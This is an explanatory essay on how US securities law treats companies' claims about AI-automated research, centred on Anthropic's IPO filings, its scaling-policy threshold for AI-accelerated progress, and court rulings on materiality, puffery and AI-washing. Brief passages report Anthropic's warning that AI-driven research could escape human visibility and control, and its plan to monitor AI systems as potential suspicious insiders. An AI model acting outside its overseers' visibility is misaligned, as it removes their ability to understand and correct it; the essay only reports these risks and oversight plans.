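Anthropic was less guarded in its roadshow, the presentation in which a company pitches its shares to investors. The roadshow began on 10 November with a video that Willison (2026), a software developer, transcribed because he could find no official transcript. Anthropic said in the video that it looks for "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train equally good models with less computing. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing do the work of 100. Anthropic expected to find multipliers faster as it approached recursive self-improvement, and said that Claude "will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself".

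That forecast is undated and unhedged. In the same video, Anthropic made a claim about past work that would be much easier to check. It said its Mythos model had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help, and that adapting to a new kind of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months. Section 11 would not normally apply to a roadshow video, but Section 12(a)(2) of the same Act can, because it lets buyers sue over material falsehoods in communications used to sell an offering. The seller has a defence if it took reasonable care.

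In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), Mills put the risk-factor section of Anthropic's S-1 at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the company had played down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated the problem of controlling AI as routine.

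Anthropic warned in the filing that as it uses Claude to speed up its own research, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", which people might then find difficult to understand and control. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared this part of the filing across its first three versions and found that Anthropic had changed it significantly each time.

### A threshold for faster progress

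Most of those changes concerned a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules that tie its safety measures to what its AI can do. Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways, the first of which is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. On 9 November, in the technical report on its new Mythos 5.2 model, Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to being able to do this.

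The second is a dramatic acceleration of progress attributable to AI. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace. It uses two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. A substantial part of the doubling must plausibly come from automation rather than from extra staff or computing. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

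This is close to a progress multiple of two, which the policy distinguishes from doubling researchers' productivity. The code figures in the filings give only a rough idea of how close Anthropic might be to that multiple. Under Kwa's simplest formula, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, a 45-fold rise in code makes each of them about 6.7 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula turns that into a progress multiple of about 2.2, or about 1.9 if AI's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's. The essay's eightfold figure gave only about 1.5. But Anthropic's own earlier estimate implied that staff would have to work about forty times as fast to double progress, which is far more than 6.7. The same figures could therefore support the conclusion that progress has roughly doubled or that it is far from doubling.

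Anthropic also had direct evidence of an acceleration close to twofold. In a risk report in August, the company wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than twofold. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, although it thought its models had become a key reason the faster trend continued. METR reviewed the unredacted report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. By METR's calculation, the private figures implied a factor of 1.97.

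METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. The disagreement was reasonable, because a small change in method could push a factor of 1.97 past two. "Less than twofold" was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

### What Anthropic changed in November

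In the original S-1, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. The change matters because courts can treat a warning that something might happen as misleading if it has already happened.

The essay had raised a vaguer version of the same worry. Favaro and Clark wrote that in a future where AI builds its own successors, people might be unable to build and verify the tools needed to tell which trend they were on. The November admission was about Anthropic's actual record, but it concerned any significant acceleration, so it does not establish that AI caused the one the company missed.

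In its 2 November amendment, Anthropic also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Most of the amendment's news was financial, including a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, which Rijo (2026) covered in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Eight days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The day before, it had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That statement is compatible with what it told investors, which was about the company's overall direction and not about Mythos 5.2 alone.

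A good reason to let expectations count is that Anthropic's safeguards could arrive too late if it waited for proof. Anthropic described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators", since a benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that produced it. But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

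Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans under the policy to record all critical development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. It also plans to test systematically whether its models follow human intentions, and to publish reports with outside review. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

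Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page as of 12 November. Anyone who followed the company's safety work but not its share sale could easily have missed one of its most important safety decisions of the year. Securities law probably encouraged Anthropic to disclose the decision, because leaving out-of-date wording in a registration statement is risky. A company that wasn't raising money would have felt much less pressure to disclose it.

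Outsiders do not yet know why Anthropic revised the passages. SEC staff may have asked for changes, or the company's lawyers may have noticed the problem themselves. The SEC waits at least 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect before releasing its correspondence about it, so any correspondence with Anthropic will not be public before mid-December.

### Where the offering stands

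Anthropic has completed its share sale. On 17 November, it proposed to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, nearly all of them newly issued by the company, in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next day it set the price at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November and opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

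Section 11 no longer covers the wording that Anthropic replaced in November, but it does cover the code figures if they remained in the final version. For now, buyers would have little reason to sue over them, because Section 11 damages are measured from the price a buyer paid, capped at the $83 offering price. Somebody who paid $111.50 could recover nothing for a fall to $90. If the shares drop below $83, the difference between 8, 35 and 45 could become worth suing over.

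## When a claim about automation is material to investors

A buyer who sued over Anthropic's figures for code per engineer would have to show that a figure was wrong and that the error was material, under both Rule 10b-5 and Section 11. Companies accused of misleading investors often argue that a claim was immaterial and also puffery, meaning too vague for anyone to rely on. Materiality is hard to predict because it depends on what else investors knew at the time.

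### The reasonable investor and the total mix

The test for materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and put five nominees on its ten-member board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve selling all of TSC's assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the document the companies sent to shareholders left out important facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

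A lower court had ruled for Northway, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies that could be liable for leaving out almost anything would protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important. Northway had to show a substantial likelihood that the fact would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available", but not that anyone would have voted differently.

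The Court did not find it obvious that the president's role was material, because the document had already told shareholders about National's 34% stake, its five directors and their jobs at National. Similarly, if a company has reported that AI writes 88% of its code, failing to mention a later rise to 90% probably wouldn't matter to investors. Omitting the 90% figure could matter a great deal at a company where investors believed the share was still 50%.

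The Court left such judgments mainly to whoever decides the facts at trial, usually a jury. A judge should find an omission material without a trial only if it is so obviously important that reasonable people could not disagree. Even a large numerical gap may not meet that standard. Owners of TSC's preferred shares could calculate from the document that the deal paid them 27% more than the market price. Using earlier share prices and a bank's lower valuation of part of the payment, the figure was 19%. The Court left for trial whether the document had misled shareholders and whether the difference was material. So a company that reports that AI writes 90% of its code when the true figure is 82% can't be sure how a court would treat the error.

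### Uncertain events

Much of the value of AI research automation depends on events that may never happen. The U.S. Supreme Court considered uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a materials manufacturer, began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in 1976. In 1977 and 1978 it made three public statements denying that it was in merger talks or knew of anything that would explain heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, arguing that the denials had kept the price down.

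In Basic v. Levinson, the Supreme Court held that whether merger talks are material depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would affect the company. The Court rejected Basic's argument that talks are not material until the two sides agree on the price and structure of the deal. A takeover is the most important event in a small company's life, so talks about one can be material at an early stage, even if most such talks fail.

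The Court suggested judging the deal's probability by how seriously senior managers took it, for example whether the board had passed resolutions or instructed investment bankers. Comparable evidence about automation might include a budget that assumes faster research, a decision to stop hiring junior researchers, or a formal finding that the company has met its own threshold for accelerated progress.

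AI companies may feel that their internal estimates are too tentative for investors to interpret. The Court rejected that kind of argument, quoting another judge's remark that it "assumes that investors are nitwits". Companies may also worry that disclosure would help their rivals. The Court considered secrecy relevant to whether a company has to speak, but not to whether the information is important. A company with good reasons for secrecy can stay silent, but it can't issue a false denial.

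Suppose a company would be worth $900 billion without any gain from automating its research, and has a 5% chance of raising that value by 30% through automation. Success would add $270 billion, so the expected gain is $13.5 billion, or 1.5% of the company's value. Shares in large technology companies often move that much on an ordinary day.

The possibility could still be material under *Basic*. A gain of $270 billion would be huge for almost any company, and a reasonable investor might want to know that it was a serious prospect, even if an unlikely one. The harm from a false claim could also be much greater than 1.5%, because investors lose the difference between what the company led them to believe and the truth. If exaggerated claims persuaded them that the chance of success was 40%, they would value the company at $1,008 billion instead of $913.5 billion. Learning the truth would cost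 them $94.5 billion, about 9% of their investment and seven times the expected gain. But if investors had already put the chance at 5%, disclosing it would not change their valuation.

The company would have several good answers. It could say that the 5% and the 30% are guesses, whereas Combustion had made an offer at a definite price. Rivals might automate their research just as quickly, and competition would then erase the gain. In a footnote, the Court declined to address other kinds of speculative information, such as earnings forecasts, and a prediction about automation looks more like a forecast than a merger negotiation. Any large AI company also faces dozens of events that each have a 5% chance of happening, from lawsuits to chip shortages, and reporting them all would bury investors in information, as the Court warned in *TSC*.

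These answers are persuasive if investors complain only that the company did not share a guess. They are much weaker if the company said its research was accelerating while its own measurements showed no acceleration. The company's size also matters. A startup worth $2 billion with a 5% chance of becoming ten times as valuable has an expected gain of $900 million, or 45%.

The Court also made it easier for investors to prove that they relied on a false claim, as they must under Rule 10b-5. Few people who buy Alphabet shares have read its blog posts about AI-written code. But if shares trade in an efficient market, a court can presume that investors relied on the price, which reflects most public information. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the claim did not affect the price. People who buy shares privately in an unlisted AI company must normally prove that they relied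 on the claim itself.

### Why no percentage settles the question

A defendant might also argue that an expected gain of 1.5% is too small to matter. The Supreme Court rejected a different numerical cut-off in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx, a drug manufacturer, argued that reports of side effects were material only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. The law firm Proskauer noted that the Court relied on the "total mix" of information instead.

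The ruling matters for trials of AI tools, which are often small. For example, the time that returning developers saved in METR's second experiment was not statistically significant. If an AI company got the same result from a trial on its own researchers, it could not dismiss the result as immaterial solely because it was not statistically significant.

Companies and auditors have often treated accounting errors below 5% as immaterial. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), SEC staff considered a company that had overstated its net income by 4%. They accepted the 5% threshold as a first step in assessing such an error, but wrote that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A smaller error can be material if it hides a change in a trend, turns a loss into a profit or helps managers earn a bonus. A deliberate error also suggests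 that managers expected investors to care about the result.

The same reasoning can apply to automation figures. Suppose AI's share of a company's code fell from 80% to 78%, but the company reported 81%. The error is three percentage points, but it turns a decline into growth. If executives received a bonus for reaching 80%, an error of one point could matter. SEC staff also recognized that larger errors may be immaterial when a quantity is hard to measure precisely. A 10% error is therefore more likely to be material in a share of code counted from editor logs than in an estimate, based on interviews, of how many times faster AI makes progress.

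But the staff were writing about errors in financial statements, and their bulletin is not a binding rule of the Commission. The 5% starting point can't simply be applied to automation. A company that reports a code share of 84% instead of 80% has made a 5% error, but investors can't tell from that percentage how the mistake affects the company's value. For the same reason, an expected gain below 5% in the $900 billion example does little to show that the claim is immaterial. *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (Thomson Reuters, 2024) reports that experts told an SEC advisory committee on the bulletin's 25th anniversary that the bulletin did not need changing.

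### Silence and half-truths

A company can keep even a material fact secret unless it has a duty to disclose it. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Basic* that silence without such a duty is not misleading under Rule 10b-5, and that "no comment" usually counts as silence. It acknowledged that if a company truthfully denies rumours whenever they are false, saying "no comment" can reveal that a rumour is true. An AI company could similarly reveal that a model had met a safety threshold if it regularly announced that none had and then stopped.

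The leading recent case on silence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016, the United Nations shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%.

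Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. It argued that Macquarie had violated a separate SEC rule, Item 303, which requires companies to report known trends and uncertainties reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. The Court unanimously held that an investor must identify a statement that the omission made misleading, so a violation of Item 303 is not enough on its own. Rule 10b-5(b) therefore covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The SEC can still enforce Item 303.

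The Court contrasted this with Section 11, which covers registration statements that omit a material fact "required to be stated therein". An investor can sue over such an omission without identifying a statement that the omission made misleading.

A company might correctly report that AI writes 90% of its code but not publish its measured progress multiple of 1.1, which means that AI makes its progress only 10% faster. If it reports only the code share, it probably has not violated Rule 10b-5(b). An investor could argue that the company published the 90% figure because it expected readers to infer much faster research, but a court might well reply that AI's share of the code and the speed of research are separate subjects.

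The case becomes much stronger if the company adds that AI has "transformed the pace of our research", because it has then raised the subject of speed while leaving out its own best evidence, which suggests the opposite. Caveats make a half-truth harder to prove. In June, for example, Anthropic wrote that its eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, so a reader could hardly claim that the company had presented the two as equal.

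Omissions can also lead investors to underestimate automation. Suppose the company stresses that people still direct its research and says that AI has made little difference to the pace, when it has measured a progress multiple of 2.5. Shareholders who sell because they expect slow progress could lose money, as Basic's shareholders said they had. Rule 10b-5 therefore covers companies that understate automation, even if their aim is to avoid regulation, though investors would still have to prove scienter.

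The company might have to discuss its progress multiple of 1.1 in a registration statement even if it said nothing about speed. No standard form requires a progress multiple, but Item 303 could require the company to disclose the underlying problem if slow progress was a known trend reasonably likely to reduce its revenue. Omitting that disclosure could then lead to liability under Section 11.

This gives companies a small incentive not to measure their progress multiple, since they can't be accused of hiding a result they never calculated. But a company whose safety rules depend on how much AI speeds up progress has to try to measure it.

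### What the SEC expects of a published metric

SEC guidance published in the Federal Register (2020) covers metrics that companies disclose voluntarily in "management's discussion and analysis", the part of a filing where managers explain the company's results. Its examples include same-store sales, daily active users, staff turnover and data breaches. The list is not exhaustive, so the guidance could also cover the share of a company's code written by AI.

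The SEC generally expects a company to define each metric clearly, explain how it calculates the number, and state why the number is useful to investors and how managers use it. The company should also consider whether it needs to disclose any underlying estimates or assumptions to avoid misleading people. For a metric such as the share of code written by AI, explaining the usefulness is harder than defining the number, because the company would have to connect the share to its business without implying that research speeds up in proportion. If managers don't use the figure, investors might reasonably conclude that the company reports it for marketing.

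If a company changes how it calculates a metric, it should consider explaining what changed, why, and how the change affected the results, to the extent that these are material. It may also need to recalculate earlier figures. A company that used to count only merged code and now includes scripts should say so. Anthropic's investors would need the same information to interpret its rising figures for code per engineer. The SEC also reminded companies to maintain controls that keep material metrics accurate and consistent. For the share of code written by AI, that might mean keeping attribution logs and having someone outside the engineering team check the calculation.

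Published metrics should also broadly match the ones managers use to run the business. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb suggested that companies check their earnings releases, investor presentations and possibly internal management reports for metrics missing from their filings. In correspondence reproduced by JD Supra, a legal publishing site, SEC staff noted that News Corporation cited measures such as broadcast subscribers on its earnings calls. The staff asked the company to discuss those measures in its filing if it used them to manage the business, or to explain why it didn't need to. The company agreed to add comparative figures to future filings.

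SEC staff could ask Alphabet a similar question about the figures its executives have given on earnings calls for the share of its code written by AI. Now that Pichai says Google tracks productivity and quality instead, the staff could ask about those measures, which would probably tell investors more. Alphabet could reply that none of these figures is a key measure for a company of its size. The guidance does not require companies to publish the share of code written by AI or specifically address what they should say when they stop publishing it.

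### Are automation figures too remote from earnings?

Writing more code with AI raises a company's profit only if AI saves researchers time, the saved time speeds up research, and faster research produces models that customers will pay more for. Each step is uncertain, and the effect can shrink at every one, as the earlier calculations of the progress multiple showed. If rivals automate at the same rate, most of the benefit may go to customers through lower prices. For Alphabet, which still earns most of its revenue from advertising, an error of a few percentage points in the reported share of code written by AI would probably be immaterial.

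Investors value AI companies largely on expected future profits, and some of those companies say that these profits depend on automation. Google DeepMind's Sekhon has suggested that this is true of the whole industry, and Mowshowitz found a similar message in Anthropic's S-1. A company that has described automation as essential to its survival will find it hard to argue later that a false claim about its progress on automation was trivial. SEC staff wrote in *Bulletin No. 99* that an error about a small part of a business is more likely to be material if managers have presented that part as important to future profits.

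The Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (July 2026 draft) also supports a broad view of what investors may need. The nonprofit, which works with companies and civil society groups, suggests that companies consider how AI affects their research and development, competitive position and valuation. But the draft leaves the definition of materiality to existing law and reporting standards, and warns that unnecessary detail can obscure important information.

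Share prices may eventually provide better evidence of what investors consider important. SEC staff regard past price reactions to similar disclosures as a useful guide, though too imprecise to rely on alone. Anthropic listed its shares too recently for them to have much price history.

For companies like Anthropic, the stronger argument is that automation is central to their value, but that doesn't make every figure material. A false statement about whether Anthropic had met its threshold for doubled progress would very likely be material, because it would mislead investors about how close the company was to carrying out its plan and whether it would soon need costly safeguards. Reporting a code share of 90% instead of 88% would probably be immaterial. A claim that engineers produce 45 times as much code, when a consistent method would give 15 times, is a closer case. Its materiality would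 depend on how much the company had relied on the number to persuade investors that its research was accelerating, and how clearly it had explained that more code does not mean equally faster progress.

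## Vague boasts and statements of opinion

Some of the claims that matter most to investors are also the vaguest. Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind Google DeepMind's growing capabilities, a subject few shareholders would have thought trivial. A court might still dismiss a suit over the remark because it considers the remark puffery, a claim that nobody can test and no reasonable investor would rely on. Statements of opinion, such as "we believe AI has doubled our speed", have weaker protection from such suits.

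### What counts as puffery

Cigna, an American health insurer, said in its code of ethics that it was important to act lawfully and with integrity. Shareholders sued after serious regulatory violations came to light. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled against them in *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019). Judge José Cabranes wrote that such generic statements "do not invite reasonable reliance". A company can value compliance and still be bad at it, so the violations did not prove the statements false.

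More detailed statements can change the result. In 2014 the same court allowed a suit against JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar company that described its pollution equipment and round-the-clock monitoring teams without mentioning serious pollution problems at its plant. Midpage's summary of *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019) lists the JinkoSolar case as a contrast, because detailed descriptions of compliance can amount to assurances. An AI company that says it automates research "responsibly" is in Cigna's position, but one that says a human reviews every change its agents make to training code is closer to JinkoSolar's.

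The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took a similar approach in *Macomb County Employees' Retirement System v. Align Technology, Inc* (2022). Align, which makes clear dental aligners, had praised its business in China while growth there was slowing. The court held that six of the statements were puffery, as Simpson Thacher reported in *Market Growth and Sales Performance Statements Determined to Be Non-Actionable Puffery* (2022). But Align's sales in China were still rising. *Ninth Circuit Panel Holds Investors Should Know Better*, by Faruqi & Faruqi, a law firm that represents investors, points out that the same praise could have been actionable if sales had fallen.

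Companies have more legal room to exaggerate the size of an improvement than to claim one that doesn't exist. A company whose tools make research 10% faster could probably say that AI is "supercharging" its work. That claim would be much riskier if the company's own trials showed that the tools slowed researchers down.

Executives can also lose the protection by comparing the present with the past. Quality Systems, which sold software to medical practices, told investors that its pipeline of likely sales was holding up or growing. Investors sued, alleging that executives had access to sales data showing a decline. A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Ninth Circuit revived it (*In re Quality Systems, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2017). The optimistic statements went beyond puffery because they described the past and present state of something the company tracked.

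An AI company could make the same mistake when answering a question. Suppose an analyst asks whether researchers are using the company's agents less, and internal logs show that use has halved. If the company replies, "AI is transforming our research as much as ever," it is making a false statement about a trend, even though the same words would sound like a slogan on their own.

### When an opinion can mislead

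The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. Investors argued that Omnicare was liable under Section 11 because its belief was wrong. The Supreme Court disagreed, since a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But the Court also said that a company cannot avoid liability simply by starting a sentence with "we believe".

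The Court described three ways in which stating an opinion can break the law. The speaker may not hold the opinion. The statement may contain a false supporting fact, as in "I believe our televisions have the sharpest picture because we use a patented technology that our rivals lack", when the rivals have it too. Or it may omit facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will assume that it made some serious inquiry and did not ignore its lawyers' advice.

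*Omnicare* concerned Section 11, but the Ninth Circuit extended the three tests to claims under Rule 10b-5 in *City of Dearborn Heights Act 345 Police & Fire Retirement System* (2017), an earlier case against Align.

Consider a chief executive who says, "I believe AI has tripled the speed of our research", on the basis of a staff survey.

The investors' first option is to show that the executive was insincere, perhaps with an email telling the board that the real gain was about 30%. Under the Ninth Circuit's version of the test, they must also show that the stated belief was untrue, which is unusually difficult because research speed is so hard to measure. The email would help with both points, but the company would reply that the 30% figure was also a guess.

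A supporting fact is easier to prove false than an opinion. If the executive adds that "our whole research staff told us so" and only 40 of 600 people answered, anyone with the survey results can find the error. The same is true if the executive says that "the typical researcher" reported a threefold gain when the median answer was 1.5.

The omission test would probably matter most. Even if the survey was sound and staff do work three times as fast, research would be only about 1.8 times as fast under Greenblatt's rough formula, with computing power unchanged. If an executive knew that the survey asked about individual productivity, and that the company's own analysts put the gain in research speed at less than twofold, they would be leaving out facts that conflict with what listeners would assume.

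The investors would not necessarily win. The Supreme Court said that an opinion is not misleading just because the company knows a fact that weighs against it, and reasonable people already know that surveys are imperfect. The Court also noted that investors do not expect a registration statement to contain the offhand judgments people make in daily life, so an omission that would make the claim misleading in an S-1 might be harmless in a podcast. The executive could avoid most of the risk by giving the survey question, the number of answers and the company's own doubts, as Anthropic largely did in its June essay.

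### Tesla's self-driving claims

The litigation over Tesla's driver-assistance technology shows how courts apply these rules to claims about automation. Investors alleged that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, misled them between 2019 and 2023 about how safe the technology was, what it could do and when it would be fully autonomous. A federal court in California dismissed the suit in September 2024.

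The judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, treated several of the statements as puffery. Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* quotes her finding that "absurdly safe" and "superhuman" were "not objectively verifiable". She thought statements that Tesla was "aiming" to release the technology that year were too vague to rely on and were also protected by the safe harbor for forecasts. But Tesla had also claimed that safety "bears out in the statistics" and referred to "objective numbers". Investors could check these appeals to data, and Jacobsen and Liu note in *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions* (2026) that the puffery defence did not cover them.

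The investors lost anyway, and they lost again on appeal to the Ninth Circuit in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). Without relying on puffery, the appeals court held that the investors had not adequately alleged that any of the statements were false, or that Tesla and Musk had made them with scienter.

Much depended on the exact words. Musk had said that the technology was "capable of zero intervention drives", but the court held that this did not mean it was fully autonomous, especially since Musk had mentioned that he still had to intervene. Because Tesla required "a fully attentive driver", the court read the safety claims as comparing a driver who used the technology with one who did not. At least four of the eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and the investors had not shown that Musk did not honestly believe them. Musk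 said he was deeply involved in the engineering, but the investors could not show that he had learned anything through that work that contradicted his statements.

This reading of "capable" could help AI companies. A company whose agents have completed a research project without human help twice in a hundred attempts might say that they are capable of doing so. By the same reasoning, that statement would be accurate, at least if the company had also said that people usually step in. Investors would need a success rate to know what normally happens.

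The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts. The panel refused to rehear the case, as Mealey's reported in *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). Another investor sued in Texas in August 2025, and Tesla asked that court in April 2026 to dismiss what it called "nearly identical allegations", according to Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*.

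### Who does the work, AI or people

The rulings most relevant to AI research automation concern companies that allegedly presented human work as the work of machines. All of them came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the investors' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so a claim that is allowed to proceed has not been proved.

GigaCloud, an e-commerce company, told investors in its offering documents that it used "complex AI software" in its logistics. Former employees said the system relied on manual calculations and about 100 IT workers. In January 2025, a federal court in New York let the Section 11 claims over the AI statement proceed but dismissed general praise of the company's technology as puffery, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Grants In Part And Denies In Part* (2025). GigaCloud later settled for $2.75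 million, according to Kessler Topaz's *GigaCloud Technology Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*.

Two months after the GigaCloud ruling, a federal court in Michigan examined claims about Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors (GM), in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*. Investors alleged that remote workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The court reached different conclusions about four descriptions of the same cars:

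| Words | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The human out of the loop" | Claim survived the falsity test | Investors could take it to mean no human input at all |
| "Fully driverless" | Dismissed | GM had consistently explained that it meant no driver in the car, and Cruise had disclosed the remote workers |
| "Level 4" autonomy | Claim survived the falsity test | An engineering standard defined the term, and remote workers allegedly did some of the driving 2–4% of the time |
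| "Safer than a human driver" | Dismissed | The investors gave no comparable facts about human drivers |

Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, concluded that technical terms are riskier than plain English because judges hesitate to evaluate them without a trial. That is only part of the explanation, since "human out of the loop" is fairly plain English and the legal claim over it survived. GM won on "fully driverless" largely because it had explained the words. It lost on "Level 4" because an outside body had defined the term and the cars allegedly fell short of that definition.

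Google's boast about "fully autonomous digital task forces" probably resembles "fully driverless", since Google said in the same post that engineers approved the AI's code. A company that said its agents run experiments with no human in the loop would be at much greater risk. OpenAI's own data, for example, showed that people often had to step in during longer tasks. Research automation has no accepted equivalent of Level 4, so companies can still choose what "automated" means.

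The investors had limited success. The Michigan court dismissed the Level 4 claims against GM itself because the investors had not shown scienter. It later dismissed all remaining claims against GM and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. The investors were still seeking approval to proceed as a class in June, as Kim reported in *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit* (2026).

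Courts have ruled similarly on claims about what AI products can do. Upstart, an online lending platform, called its AI "magical" and said that its model could approve more loans at lower rates than traditional systems. According to Mealey's (2023), a federal court in Ohio held that the first claim was puffery but the second was verifiable. In August 2025, a California court dismissed a suit that investors had brought against GitLab, which sells software development tools. Pao and colleagues attribute the dismissal partly to GitLab's constant use of phrases such as "we believe" and "we feel". The investors' factual case was also weak, because the three former employees they relied on could not identify any feature that had underperformed.

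These suits often fail for lack of evidence. Investors in Innodata, a data engineering company, alleged that it "did no artificial intelligence itself", according to CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026). A New Jersey court dismissed the suit in April 2026 but allowed the investors to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm*. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) examined nine early rulings in AI-related suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025. Companies won at least a partial dismissal in all nine.

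A company that sells shares privately can face a fraud claim under state law instead. In 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many of the country's corporate disputes, granted partial summary judgment in a fraud case over AI claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), the ruling indicates that a company can be liable if it attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product.

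### A ladder from boast to fact

These decisions make it possible to estimate how a court would treat typical claims about research automation, from the vaguest to the most precise.

| Sentence | Likely treatment | What could make it actionable |
|---|---|---|
| "AI is transforming our research." | Puffery | Proof that the company knew AI was no help at all |
| "AI is a major factor in our faster releases." | Probably puffery | Internal findings that the cause was something else, such as extra computing |
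| "We believe AI has tripled our research speed." | Opinion | Insincerity, a false supporting fact or a misleading omission |
| "AI writes most of our code." | Loosely stated fact | A share clearly below half |
| "Our researchers report working three times as fast." | Fact about a survey | A different survey result, or omitting that the question covered only coding |
| "Our agents run experiments with no human in the loop." | Fact | Regular human intervention |
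| "AI wrote 90% of merged code in September." | Fact | A materially different count |

The puffery defense starts to weaken with the phrase "major factor". The phrase has no threshold, but it is a claim about cause, which a company may have investigated. If Google DeepMind had studied its Gemini 4 releases and found that AI's help saved two days out of six months, Kavukcuoglu's remark would be hard to defend as puffery. Without such a study, a judge would probably dismiss a legal claim over the remark.

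The phrase "most of our code" is no longer protected as a vague boast, even without a number, because "most" means more than half. Investors who sued would still face the problem that the company had not defined the phrase. The company could argue that it meant new code, or code that AI had helped to write, and in the GM case a consistent public explanation was enough to defeat a claim. An explanation first given after a lawsuit was filed would be much less convincing.

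The sentence about September has almost no protection from either doctrine, but it can be the safest of the seven because it is true if the logs show 90% and the company has defined its terms. A company that talks about transformation has to rely on a judge finding its words too vague to mean anything specific.

### Does the law reward vagueness?

A company that reports that AI wrote 60% of its code takes some risk, since the count may be wrong. Saying that AI is transforming its research carries almost no risk and sounds better. Pao and colleagues expect companies to "gravitate toward broader, less precise descriptions" while courts struggle with technical terms, and they call this trend unfortunate. The GitLab ruling gives companies a similar incentive to put "we believe" before any uncertain claim.

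The usual reply is that investors discount vague talk. If they ignore words like "transforming", a company gains nothing by using them and has to publish real figures to raise its share price. Alphabet and Anthropic have continued to publish numbers despite the legal risk, which gives this argument some support.

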